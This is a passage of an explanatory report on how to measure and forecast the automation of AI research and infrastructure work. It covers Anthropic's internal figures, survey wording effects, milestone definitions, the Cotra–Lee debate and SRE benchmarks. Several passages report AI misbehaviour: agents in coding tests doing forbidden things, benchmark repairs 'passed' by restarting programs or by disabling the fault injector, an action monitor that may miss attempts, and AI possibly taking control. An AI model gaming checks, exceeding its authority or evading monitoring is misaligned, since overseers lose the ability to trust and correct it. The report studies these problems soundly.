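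The share can also grow without people giving up any work. Suppose a team has 100 research tasks, all led by people, and then uses Claude to run 35 small experiments that nobody would have bothered with before. Claude now leads 35 of 135 tasks, or 26%, while the people still lead the same 100. To find out whether AI had replaced anyone's work, Anthropic would have to follow a fixed set of tasks over time.

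Using Claude as the rater creates another problem. An AI judge can become too lenient as models improve, as the Remote Labor Index's judge did. If a newer version of Claude is more generous about what counts as leading, Anthropic's index could rise even if nothing else changed. Anthropic could test for this by having one version rate the records from both February and August, and by asking people to rate a random sample without seeing Claude's ratings. Rating errors alone probably can't explain a change from under 1% to 26%, but they could easily shift the 26% by several percentage points.

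The February figure fits the result of the Opus 4.6 survey, which Anthropic ran at about the same time, but doesn't independently confirm it. Staff take time to change how they work, so they may not yet have let a model lead tasks it could lead.

Survey comments about Claude's lack of taste have a rough counterpart in work records. According to gentic.news, Anthropic compared the next steps that models and people chose in research sessions. The best model's choice was better 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026. That would be a notable gain in judgement, but the figures depend on who decides which step is better and which moments they choose to compare.

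### Who checks the figures

AI companies have reasons both to overstate and to understate how much work their models can do. A high automation figure impresses customers and investors, while a finding that a model could replace a researcher may oblige the company to take costly precautions. These incentives can influence the results even if nobody cheats, because someone has to choose which records to include and where to draw the line between a model collaborating on work and leading it.

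For now, outsiders mostly have to trust the companies. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reports that Anthropic plans to bring in evaluators from several outside organisations and give them access to its systems and data comparable to an employee's. These evaluators could sample the tasks that Claude supposedly led and ask the researchers involved what happened. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that the company will publish its measures regularly, which would make it harder to drop one that becomes inconvenient.

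*When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, concludes that existing evidence is not enough to measure or forecast the automation of AI research, and that access to that evidence depends almost entirely on what companies choose to release. OpenAI itself says companies should have to track their progress publicly.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose 14 metrics for this purpose. They include staff surveys and randomised comparisons of people with and without AI, but also several that don't depend on anyone's opinion of a model. They recommend using the metrics together, since other causes can move any one of them:

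| Metric | What a change could mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| How researchers spend their time | A shift from writing code to checking AI's work | A reorganisation or a new project |
| Number of researchers | Fewer people needed for the same research | Budget cuts, or hiring for expansion |
| Share of research spending that goes on capital, such as computing power | AI doing more of the work that staff did | More expensive chips |
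| AI use in high-stakes decisions | People trusting AI's judgement more | Pressure to decide faster |
| Faults found later in AI-produced work | Too little checking | More careful searches for faults |

Chan and colleagues are as interested in oversight as in automation. They define the oversight gap as the difference between the oversight AI research needs and the oversight it gets. If a company used AI for more high-stakes decisions while finding more faults in AI-produced work, the two together would be more worrying than either alone. An index like Anthropic's can't show the oversight gap, because the share of work that Claude leads would be the same whether people checked the results carefully or approved them unread.

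Anthropic has begun to publish some figures on oversight. About 30,000 agents were working on its main internal platform at any time in August, and an automated monitor screened every action before an agent took it. The monitor blocked about one decision in 47,000. Such a low rate could mean that the agents rarely tried anything they shouldn't, or that the monitor missed most such attempts.

Some of the proposed metrics reveal trade secrets, so Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect them in confidence and perhaps publish only totals for the industry. They think outside researchers could already estimate staff numbers and the use of computing power from public sources, and could build time-tracking software for companies. Epoch AI suggests asking researchers in surveys how much AI helps with each task on its list, rather than asking for one figure for the whole job. The answers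 would still be self-reports, but they would be easier to compare with records of the same tasks.

None of the activity measures show whether the research itself is getting better, so METR recommends that Anthropic also track algorithmic efficiency, the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. If agents ran ten times as many experiments and efficiency improved no faster than before, most of those experiments probably contributed little. If efficiency improved much faster while the number of researchers stayed the same, AI would be a plausible cause, although extra computing power for experiments could have the same effect.

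## Defining automation milestones for forecasts

AI companies' records show how much work AI does under human direction. Forecasters usually want to know about later developments, such as when AI could do that work without human direction. They have to define a milestone before they can forecast its date, and the wording can change the forecast by decades.

### Every task and every occupation

AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times since 2016 about when machines will outperform people at everything. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the 2023 survey, in which 2,778 people each received one of two versions of the question at random.

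One version asked about "high-level machine intelligence", which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers".

The other question was about the "full automation of labor", which arrives "when all occupations are fully automatable". An occupation is fully automatable "when unaided machines can accomplish it better and more cheaply than human workers". Full automation was then restated as the point when people could build such machines for every occupation.

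Both versions told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption".

The combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. Each person gave three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. Neither date is therefore the median respondent's answer, though both are often called medians.

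The same gap appears in every round of the survey:

| Survey | 50% chance for every task | 50% chance for every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The 2016 forecast of 122 years for occupations comes from *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. AI Impacts published the 2024 results only in September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the answers date from December 2024, and only about 10% of invited researchers responded. Staff at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts sampled from.

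### Why the dates should nearly match

If an occupation consists of tasks, machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Anyone who sees a 50% chance that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 should therefore see at least a 50% chance that they will be able to do every occupation by then. *High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, an online post about the survey, says that Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, meant "task" broadly enough to include a whole occupation as one complicated task. Since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the two groups probably didn't hold very different views about AI.

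Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. People who got the occupation version first gave dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation that they expected to be among the last to become automatable. Someone who has just thought of a job that is very hard to automate may well give a later date than someone who reads "every task" and pictures ordinary tasks. Computer and mathematical jobs were the most common answer, so many of these AI researchers apparently thought of work like their own.

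The task version also included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the occupation version didn't. A respondent who feared a war or a ban on AI research might have allowed for it only in the occupation version. Others may have ignored the instruction about feasibility and guessed when employers would replace their staff.

The word "occupation" may also have made people think of physical work, while "task" didn't. This seems unlikely to explain most of the gap, because respondents to the same survey gave a 50% chance that within 17 years AI could install the electrical wiring in a new house. They put even solving a famous open problem in mathematics only 27 years away. Their dates for individual hard tasks were much closer to 2047 than to 2116.

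Some respondents may also have had a sensible reason to give different dates. If a task is only a bounded assignment, a job includes more than its tasks. AI Impacts intended a broader meaning but didn't define "task" in the survey. It could find out how much each explanation matters by changing one feature of the survey at a time, for example by asking about tasks after the warm-up questions on occupations.

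Another change in wording doubled the forecast wait for high-level machine intelligence. Half the respondents named the year by which it would have a given chance of arriving, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 17 years. The other half gave its chance of arriving within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and their answers implied a 50% chance within 34 years. A consistent forecaster would give the same forecast either way. This effect can't explain the gap between tasks and occupations, because both groups included respondents asked each way, but the 2047 figure combines answers that separately point to about 2040 and 2057.

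*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) pools researchers' answers about tasks and occupations, which gives a 20% chance of automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. That range fairly represents the researchers' uncertainty as a group. But nobody could check whether the pooled forecast came true, because it doesn't describe a single event.

A change in wording can also move the date for a good reason, by making the milestone easier or harder. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), which reports a survey from 2019, asked when machines would do over 90% of O\*NET's tasks better than the median person paid to do them. New participants gave this a 50% chance by 2060. People who had taken part in 2016 gave a date of 2076 for high-level machine intelligence, which requires machines to do *every* task. The easier milestone got the earlier date, though part of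 the difference may come from asking different people.

### Settling a question with a list of tests

A forecasting website that scores its users has to decide whether their forecasts came true, so each question needs rules for how it will be settled. Survey questions can do without such rules because nobody has to decide whether the answers came true.

Metaculus, one such website, uses a list of tests for its question about "weakly general AI". A single system has to:

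- hold a typed conversation well enough to win the silver award in the Loebner Prize;
- score at least 90% on a hard set of Winograd schemas, which test whether a reader can tell what an ambiguous pronoun refers to;
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, working from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
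- learn the old Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms with less than 100 hours of play.

The system must also be unified enough to discuss what it is doing, for example by explaining its answer to an exam question.

These rules leave much less room for argument than "human-level" does. People who disagree about the nature of intelligence can still agree on whether a program explored 24 rooms. But the list is useful only if someone runs the tests. The Loebner Prize has not taken place since 2019, and AI companies have little reason to teach their newest model an Atari game within a fixed number of hours. Developers who train on much of the internet would also struggle to show that their data included fewer than ten SAT exams.

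An AI system could therefore have all the abilities on the list for years while the question stays open. A forecaster who gives a late date may doubt the technology, or may only doubt that anyone will organise the tests, and readers can't tell which from the date alone. The question could have reduced this problem by naming an organisation to run the tests and specifying what would replace a test that lapsed.

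The tests also have little to do with jobs. A system could pass all four and still be unable to prepare a tax return, so a forecast of "weakly general AI" shouldn't be treated as a forecast about employment.

### Settling it with a panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, leaves the decision to experts instead. Its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly collects forecasts from AI scientists, economists, people in the industry and superforecasters, who have unusually good prediction records. LEAP's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (2026) covers a survey from April and May 2026. To count as AGI in that survey, a system had to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation.

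The median panelist gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree that such a system existed before 2100. If it did happen, the median expert expected it by 2050 and the median superforecaster by 2047.

These dates are conditional on AGI arriving this century. An expert who held both median views would give AGI only a 40% chance by 2050 (half of 80%), so her date for even odds would be later. The AI Impacts dates are unconditional and also cover physical work, so comparing 2050 with 2042 would be a mistake.

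A panel can use evidence that didn't exist when someone wrote the question. If an important test lapses, the panel's members can look at whatever replaced it. They can also notice if a system passes every test but is useless in an office.

However, forecasters then have to predict people's opinions as well as AI progress, and their forecasts can be misread. According to a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario. The institute first reported this as a 23% probability of the scenario, then corrected it after criticism. If every forecaster were certain that exactly 23 out of 100 panelists would choose the rapid scenario, all their forecasts would be 23%, but the chance of a majority choosing it would be zero.

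The result also depends on who sits on the panel and how they read the definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026) reports on a poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews in October 2026. The poll defined AGI more loosely than LEAP does, as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks outside its training. Of those polled, 22.3% said AGI already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. A panel that drifted from LEAP's standard towards this one could declare AGI much sooner even if AI had not improved.

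### Settling it with a measured threshold

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated when a leading AI company would have a "superhuman coder", a milestone it defined numerically. To meet the definition, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing power. Each agent must also, on average, finish the coding involved in AI research 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer would.

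A company with 100 such engineers would therefore need 3,000 agents that together do as much coding as 90,000 copies of its best engineer. The agents don't have to choose which experiments to run, so even this system wouldn't fully replace an AI researcher.

Nobody can measure those speeds until the system exists. To get a date, Lifland and Jurkovic used METR's time horizon as a stand-in and guessed how long a horizon the coder would need at an 80% success rate:

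| Forecaster | Horizon needed (best guess) | 80% range |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland | 10 years | 1 month to 1,200 years |
| Jurkovic | 1.5 months | 16 hours to 2 working years |

The best model at the time had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, and the forecasters estimated that horizons doubled every 4.5 months. At that rate, reaching 1.5 months of working time takes about ten doublings, or a little under four years. Reaching ten years of working time takes about 16 doublings, or just over six years. Their full forecast also allowed progress to speed up or slow down, so its dates differ from these. But Lifland's full range, from a month to 1,200 years, covers about 14 doublings, or more than five years of steady progress.

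Lifland's ten-year figure looks extreme partly because of how METR times people. The estimate was six months for real work, timed using the best engineers with strong incentives to be quick. METR's tasks are tidier, and its contractors are slower than people who know the work, so the same ability corresponds to a much longer horizon on METR's scale.

Lifland and Jurkovic's second method required a time horizon of only about a month, but counted other obstacles separately. The system had to handle very large programs, work without ready-made tests, manage several connected projects, learn a company's specialised work, and become cheap and fast. Lifland's best guess for reaching the time horizon was 18 months. The best guesses for the other obstacles, including any they had overlooked, add up to about two years at 2024's rate of progress. Listing the obstacles makes the forecast easier to criticise,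 but most of the numbers are still intuitive judgements, as the forecasters say.

In May 2025, Lifland's revisions to the forecast moved the time-horizon method's median from 2027 to 2029. At the end of the year, the AI Futures Project replaced the whole model. Its new milestone is an "automated coder", a system that could take over all of an AI company's coding and get as much done as the human coders would without AI. An automated coder doesn't have to be 30 times as fast as the best engineer, so it should arrive earlier than a superhuman coder. Comparing dates from the two models without accounting for the new milestone will therefore give a wrong impression of how far the group's views have moved.

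A threshold in years of working time is also very hard to observe. METR's January 2026 suite had no task longer than about 30 hours, and a ten-year horizon is several hundred times that. The threshold is useful for calculating a date, but people would still have to judge whether the coder existed.

### Removing the people

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, defines milestones by what would happen if the human workers left. Her first example, in her newsletter Planned Obsolescence, is farming. Tractors and combine harvesters have greatly increased what farms produce, but if nobody could do any farm work, the machines would stand idle and people would starve. In every major sector of the economy, removing the workers would always have cut output to zero.

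She names three points at which this would change:

- **Adequacy**: machines can produce something without people, however little.
- **Parity**: removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people.
- **Supremacy**: removing the people would increase output, because dealing with them costs more than they contribute.

Cotra would also consider AI research fully automated if the leading company could fire all its technical staff and its technical progress would slow by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary and describes it as somewhat beyond parity.

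Suppose a research group produces 100 units of progress a year with people and AI together, 20 with AI alone and 60 with people alone. AI alone produces more than zero, so the group has reached adequacy. Removing the people would lower output by 80 units and removing the AI would lower it by 40, so the group hasn't reached parity. (The two losses add up to more than 100 because people and AI make each other more productive.) If the other figures stayed the same, AI alone would have to produce more than 60 units for parity, more than 75 for full automation and more than 100 for supremacy.

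These definitions include bottlenecks that task lists leave out. For example, an accounting firm's AI might do every task in the job description, while one partner remembers which client always forgets to mention his rental income. The AI would score 100% on a task rating, but if all the staff left, including that partner, the firm would produce fewer correct tax returns.

The definitions also prevent a common misreading of company records. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that, by November 2026, Claude was writing over 90% of the code Anthropic added to its programs. OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agents' time for every human workday, up from 3.1 in August. Research could still stop completely if the people stopped working, because both figures describe what AI does while people choose the work and correct it.

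### Where the definitions give odd results

Parity can arrive because people get worse at working without AI, even if AI gets no better at working without people. Cotra guesses that farm yields would fall by well over 90% if farmers had to give up their machines. Suppose people alone could produce 8% of today's harvest. Robots that could produce 9% on their own would then put farming at parity, even though removing the people would still cut the harvest by 91%. The same could happen in an office where the staff have forgotten how to work without software.

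Full automation doesn't always come after parity either. Computing power could limit a company's research so tightly that AI alone would produce 80 units of output, people alone 90, and both together 100. Removing the people would reduce output by only 20%, so the research is fully automated by Cotra's definition. But removing the AI would reduce output by only 10%, so the company hasn't reached parity. This case may be unlikely, but a forecaster who assumes the milestones come in a fixed order would get it wrong.

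The result also depends on the length of the trial. Cotra thinks that if agents replaced everyone in AI research today, they would get badly stuck and progress would stop within weeks. AI alone might therefore produce something in the first few days but almost nothing more over the rest of a year. A question about adequacy needs to specify the period. Preferably, it should also set a minimum output, because otherwise a single small improvement would be enough.

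### An experiment nobody runs

Cotra expects the world to miss the moment when AI first becomes adequate, because no company will dismiss its researchers for a year to see what happens. At that point AI could barely make progress alone, so handing over the research would be a terrible business decision. She thinks AI hasn't reached adequacy in AI research, but says this is "not entirely obvious", because tens of thousands of agents writing very bad code might advance the field a little over several years.

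Smaller experiments are possible. The two rejected papers in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues are evidence against adequacy for a single agent working alone, but they are little evidence about thousands of agents with a company's computers. METR's trials of programmers took away the AI instead of the people.

*Beyond benchmarks*, Mogensen and Stockton's summary of an interview with Cotra, describes some signs that outsiders could track instead. One is the share of code changes that AI both writes and reviews. This is more informative than the share it writes, because a person who checks every change may be doing work the company can't do without. Another is how much authority companies give AI over larger decisions. Cotra also recommends more randomised trials of productivity.

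All of these could mislead. A careless company might let AI review its own code before AI was good at it, and a cautious one might keep human reviewers for years after they stopped finding mistakes. A better test might be to give agents a copy of a company's code and a fixed share of its computing power, keep people out for a month, and compare the progress with that of a team of people and agents on the same budget. This would cost money and create safety risks, but far less of both than dismissing everyone.

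Cotra expects adequacy in AI research within a couple of years, parity about two years later, and supremacy within another year. If she is right, someone who says "AI will automate AI research in two years" and someone who says "in five" might agree completely about the technology but mean different milestones. Cotra also says that when a forecaster thinks powerful AI is only a few years away, a different definition can easily double or triple the median forecast.

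### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's most demanding milestone is a self-sufficient AI population, which she defines as AI systems and their physical infrastructure that could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. In a Planned Obsolescence post from the start of 2026, she thought this would more likely than not happen within ten years, and might happen within five.

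To meet the definition, AI would first have to keep itself running by repairing power stations and replacing worn-out chips. To grow, it would have to mine quartz, make silicon wafers, etch chips and put up new buildings. Over longer periods it would need new sources of energy and materials, and defences against rare disasters such as geomagnetic storms.

Cotra prefers this milestone to AGI because people with completely different expectations can appear to agree when AGI is defined by a phrase like "virtually all cognitive tasks". Some commentators said that Claude Opus 4.5 was already AGI. She disagreed but found the argument uninteresting, and she expects many of the same people to find her ten-year forecast absurd. The milestone also matters for the risk of AI killing everyone, because a system that did so before it could maintain itself would soon stop working. But she warns that AI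 might take control while still depending on people, so self-sufficiency would be a poor warning sign.

Cotra's definition mixes ability with deployment. If AI could run every power station but people still ran them, the AI population might not survive without us. Cotra accepts this because she thinks the AI industry would automate itself within a couple of years of being able to. Others expect slower adoption, at least outside that industry. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates the date when AI *could* do 90% of knowledge jobs from the date when it *does* half of them, and gives only a 50% chance that the second will follow within ten years of the first. Two people could therefore agree about what AI will be able to do and still differ by a decade on when it will be self-sufficient.

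It is also hard to say exactly when this milestone is reached. Cotra expects a period when AI does most of the research, robots are common, and nobody is sure whether the few people still involved are essential.

### Lee's objections

The journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks Cotra's forecast is far too early. In their debate, *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, with a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens.

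One of his objections concerns tacit knowledge, which people use in their work but have never written down. He imagines that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappears, leaving the machines and textbooks behind. The rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know unwritten details, such as which settings stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault.

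Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because automating chip production would be very profitable, and that by then AI may be much better at learning an unfamiliar job from textbooks and experiments. Lee doubts that replacing factory workers would bring such large gains, since most routine work is probably automated already. Cotra answers that the gain would come from building more factories, because chip makers can't keep up with demand from AI companies. Lee agrees that more factories would be profitable, but suspects that the difficulty of passing on tacit knowledge may be what limits how many get built.

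Both replies depend on something that hasn't happened. The first works only if AI has taken part in the work before the people leave, and it works less well for the thousands of obscure suppliers that nobody has much reason to automate. For those suppliers, Cotra relies on general-purpose robots and fast learning, but she also says that current AI agents are still worse than people at learning on the job.

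Lee's other main objection is that physical work takes longer to automate than software work. He wrote about a company's delivery robots six years ago, when they already seemed to work well. The company has grown a lot since, but its robots still aren't everywhere. Waymo's self-driving software handled 99% of cases ten years ago, and the remaining cases proved so hard that nobody could predict how long they would take.

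He thinks that to be self-sufficient, AI would need humanoid robots with better hands than today's and the durability of a human body. A robot that needs a new elbow motor every week is of little use, whereas an injured finger heals by itself. Cotra replies that factories already make thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of humanoid robots a year. She thinks they aren't very useful mainly because their control software isn't good enough, and she expects the software to improve quickly. She adds that very capable AI might skip robots and develop tiny machines that copy themselves as bacteria do.

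Much of the disagreement about robots is over how many robots AI would need. Cotra talks about millions, while Lee is thinking of 100 million to a billion. If factories made 10,000 useful robots this year and doubled production every year, they would have built about 10 million after ten years, but would take more than 13 years to reach 100 million. If each robot lasted only a year, about 5 million would be working in the tenth year. Lee also doubts that the doubling has started, because he doesn't think today's robots are good enough to count as useful.

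People who automate facilities sometimes leave repairs out of their definition of full automation. *Status of Accelerator Automation in the Community* (2026) grades particle accelerators on a scale whose top level requires no human operator in routine use. When something needs physical repair, the system only has to reach a safe state and call an expert. An accelerator could be fully automated by that standard and still stop permanently, perhaps within weeks, if no expert came.

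Lee expects most industries to stay in a similar position for a long time. A specialised robot might do 95% to 99% of a job while a person carries the parts to it and fixes it when it breaks. These people would be spread around the world, because a mine in Chile, for example, needs someone there. Cotra thinks thousands of people might eventually be enough to support millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would take far more people, possibly tens of millions.

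Lee and Cotra largely agree on what to watch. Both would track how many humanoid robots factories make and how good those robots are, and Lee would pay particular attention to their cost and how easy they are to repair. If specialised robots improved quickly but factories made few humanoid ones, Lee would take that as a sign that people remained essential. Cotra would count any kind of automation that replaced people in producing chips and power.

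She would also like researchers to map everything that AI depends on and estimate how many people it needs. She guesses that the number today is in the tens of millions, and Lee agreed. Researchers could update the estimate every year without removing any of these people, so it would be much easier to track than self-sufficiency.

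## Testing the claim that AI can manage infrastructure

The claim that "AI can manage infrastructure" is vague. Infrastructure might mean computing infrastructure, such as the servers and software behind a website, or physical infrastructure, such as a power grid or a chip plant. Managing it might mean fixing a fault on request, or being responsible for the whole system for a year. Combining these meanings gives four claims, and evidence for one is weak evidence for the others.

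An AI's ability to manage physical infrastructure is much harder to test. Somebody still has to replace a burst pipe after software finds the leak, and operators won't let testers break a working power station to see how an AI responds. Automating power and chip production matters most for Cotra's self-sufficient AI. Computing infrastructure is easier to test because testers can build a copy of a website, break it, and delete it afterwards. Even this work is partly physical, since disks fail and cables come loose. Epoch AI's list of AI research tasks has a separate group for keeping hardware running.

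### What the job includes

Suppose a company sells train tickets online. The engineers who keep its website working do site reliability engineering (SRE), and their main duties are:

- watching the system, which includes ignoring false alarms;
- diagnosing faults;
- repairing them;
- planning capacity, so that the site can handle the holiday rush;
- approving changes, such as a new version of the payment software;
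- handling rare failures that nobody on the team has seen before;
- reporting what happened to managers and customers.

An AI that fixes faults when asked needs only the second and third of these, and perhaps some of the sixth. An AI responsible for the site for a year needs all seven, and also has to divide its time between them.

### How testers break a website

*SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) contains 90 problems built on working copies of online services. Each service consists of many small programs managed by Kubernetes, widely used software that runs programs across a group of computers and restarts them when they crash. Simulated customers constantly send requests.

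In one problem, the testers give the program that handles user accounts a new port number, a kind of internal address. Other programs can no longer reach it, and customers' requests start to fail. The testers don't tell the AI any of this. It can read performance figures, error messages and records of each request's path through the system, and it can run commands that change the system.

The AI first submits a written diagnosis. An AI judge answers nine yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it names the right program, and the diagnosis passes with seven yeses. The judge agreed with a human expert on 95% of 100 diagnoses. The AI then tries to repair the fault, and a program checks that the fault is gone and the site is healthy again.

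Earlier suites tested less of the work. OpenRCA tests only whether the AI can identify the causes of 335 failures from recordings. AIOpsLab uses a live system but tests detecting, locating, diagnosing and repairing a fault as separate problems. It counts a repair as successful if every program is running afterwards. *ITBench* (Jha, Arora and colleagues, 2025) covers security compliance and cost control as well as reliability, and counts a fault as repaired when its alert stops.

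An alert stopping is weak evidence that the fault was repaired. Clark and colleagues report that a simple loop that repeatedly restarts programs could "solve" eight of 18 ITBench repair problems without fixing the defect. In both ITBench and AIOpsLab, the AI could also find the program that testers used to create the faults and switch it off, which would not help with a real fault. SREGym hides that program and checks the state of the site instead of the alert.

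### First and latest scores

| Test | What the AI had to do | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRCA, first results | Name the cause from recordings | About 11% |
| ITBench, 2025 | Resolve reliability problems | 11.4% |
| ITBench-AA, May 2026 | Name every cause from recordings | 47% |
| ITBench-AA, November 2026 | The same | 56.2% |
| SREGym, 34 problems taken from AIOpsLab and ITBench, 2026 | Repair a live system | 83.3% |
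| SREGym, all 90 problems, 2026 | Diagnose and repair a live system | 60.7% |

The OpenRCA figure comes from *Beyond Microservices* (2026). *DataTrace* (2026) reports that strong models still solve well under half of that suite. The suite's successor, OpenRCA 2.0, found that AI often named the right cause without supporting evidence.

The two ITBench rows at 47% and 56.2% come from a version with its own rules, so part of the jump from 11.4% is due to the change of test. Artificial Analysis and IBM's *ITBench-AA* (2026) describes 59 tasks based on recordings. An AI scores zero on a task if it misses any of the causes. Otherwise, its score is the share of the causes it named that were correct. An AI that always found the one true cause but also named one program that was not a cause would score 50%, so 56.2% is not the share of incidents solved. Claude Opus 4.7 led at first, and GPT-5.6 Sol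 now leads on the current results page, Artificial Analysis' *ITBench-AA Benchmark*.

SREGym's scores depend heavily on the kind of fault. The best system overall, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, diagnosed and repaired 60.8% of the problems taken from older suites but only 28.2% of 13 problems with new kinds of failure. In one of these, a damaged disk occasionally returned errors. Two AI systems tried it three times each, and both blamed the website's own code every time and never suggested checking the disk. Newer models may do better, since Sonnet 4.6 was already behind the best models when SREGym's latest competitors came out.

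Most of these suites have no human baseline, so it is hard to say whether a score of 60% is good. DBA-Bench, a test of database repairs, is an exception. Human database administrators safely repaired 93.4% of its cases, while the best automated system managed 17.9% (cited in *Incident-Arena*, Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026).

### Repairs that don't last

A repair can pass an immediate check and still leave work for someone else. If an engineer clears a full queue of bookings but doesn't fix the setting that caused the backlog, the queue will fill up again overnight.

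Fu and colleagues therefore grade repairs more strictly. After the AI reports that it has finished, their program monitors the site for three minutes while customer requests continue. The program also restarts the affected software or triggers the fault again, checks that no protected data has changed, and fails the AI for changing anything outside its permitted area. They tested recent models on the 20 tasks, and the best setup, GPT-6 Astra on a high reasoning setting, passed about 64% of the time.

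The AI systems were often good at finding the fault, and typically took their first correct step 3.3 minutes into the hour they were allowed. In 1,638 attempts they made every change in the reference solution, but only 59% of those attempts passed. About half of the other 41% failed only because the site was still unhealthy, often with duplicate records or a backlog that the fault had left and the AI hadn't cleared. Most of the others failed a safety check, for instance because the AI kept adjusting settings after fixing them and pushed one past its limit. Giving the models more time to reason raised the success rate across eight models only from 39.2% on the lowest reasoning setting to 43.8% on the highest, while more than doubling the cost.

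*InfraBench* (Gao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with 18 AI setups on 12 tasks. The setups passed 91.5% of checks on whether the system worked, 80.9% on whether the repair would last, and 38.9% on whether the AI had cleaned up. Only two tasks had cleanup checks, so the last figure could easily differ in another suite.

One of those two tasks came from a real incident at a university computing centre. After engineers rebuilt a server, its new digital identity no longer matched the central register, and users lost access to their data. The best attempts restored access, but nearly all of them left the incident marked as open, so the next engineer on duty would have to work out whether the problem still existed.

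Average scores also hide incomplete work. The best setup in InfraBench, Claude Code with Claude Fable 5, averaged 89.2% with partial credit but completed the whole task in only 77.8% of attempts.

### Duties without a test

Matching the suites to the seven duties shows that testers have concentrated on the middle of an incident:

| Duty | What the suites test | What they leave out |
|---|---|---|
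| Watching | Detecting faults in AIOpsLab | Weeks of mostly normal operation |
| Diagnosing | OpenRCA, ITBench-AA, SREGym | Causes outside the recorded data |
| Repairing | SREGym, Incident-Arena, InfraBench | Replacing hardware |
| Planning capacity | Nothing so far | All of it |
| Approving changes | Nothing directly | Judging a change before its release |
| Rare failures | 13 problems in SREGym | Failures nobody thought to include |
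| Reporting | Written diagnoses in SREGym | Telling managers and customers |

Few suites test how a system handles false alarms. Of the 13 that Fu and colleagues compare, only ORCA-bench fully tests cases where the right answer is to change nothing, although AIOpsLab includes some such cases. In ORCA-bench, the weakest model invented an implausible cause in 40% of its reports.

Gao and colleagues plan to add a task that involves capacity, but they haven't built it yet. A rise in traffic would use up the network addresses available to new programs, and the AI would have to redesign the allocation instead of just restoring a few programs. Even in this task, the AI would be reacting to a shortage, whereas a good engineer at the ticket company would notice in September that the site wouldn't cope in December.

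Approving changes may be the most important task that these suites leave out. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of one large cloud service in which bugs in code and settings caused 39.5% of serious incidents. The suites reward an AI for repairing such an incident, but an engineer who stopped the bad change would prevent it. There is also some evidence that AI systems are careless about the limits of their authority. Fu and colleagues cite a test in which coding agents with incomplete instructions did something they weren't allowed to do in 55.8% to 67.8% of runs.

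InfraBench includes one task involving physical equipment, in which the AI restores power to a server through a remote-control channel. Nearly every setup succeeded, but the task did not require replacing a broken power supply.

### Ninety minutes on duty

All the suites above start with a fresh system and end after one incident, so they can test whether AI can resolve faults when asked. To test whether it can be responsible for a system, evaluators have to leave it in charge while new problems arrive and earlier mistakes remain.

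Tian and colleagues tested an AI this way for 90 minutes at a time. Their program injected about 60 faults into a live online service during the first hour, with around six active at once. Some were bad software changes that had passed the usual checks. Nobody told the AI when a fault began. Every two minutes it restarted with the latest alerts and its own notes.

For each fault, the AI earned a third of a point for linking the right alerts to an incident, another third for then finding the cause, and the last third for then repairing the fault. An AI that found every cause but repaired nothing would therefore score 67 out of 100. The best of the ten methods scored 41.3. No method repaired more than 2.4% of the faults in the main runs.

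A simple program that followed fixed rules, with no language model, scored 33.5 and beat every method except the winner. Some AI systems made matters worse. One method caused about 50% more errors and delays for customers than doing nothing would have.

These results probably understate what current AI can do. Tian and colleagues used two fairly cheap models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna, on a budget of less than $8 per run. Each fault also disappeared after 4 to 12 minutes, while successful repairs typically took 7 to 13, so there was little time to earn the last third. The main runs had 60 faults in an hour, which few companies face. In easier runs with five faults, one of the methods fully handled 16.7% of them, compared with none in the main runs, although other conditions had changed too.

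### Running a shop for months

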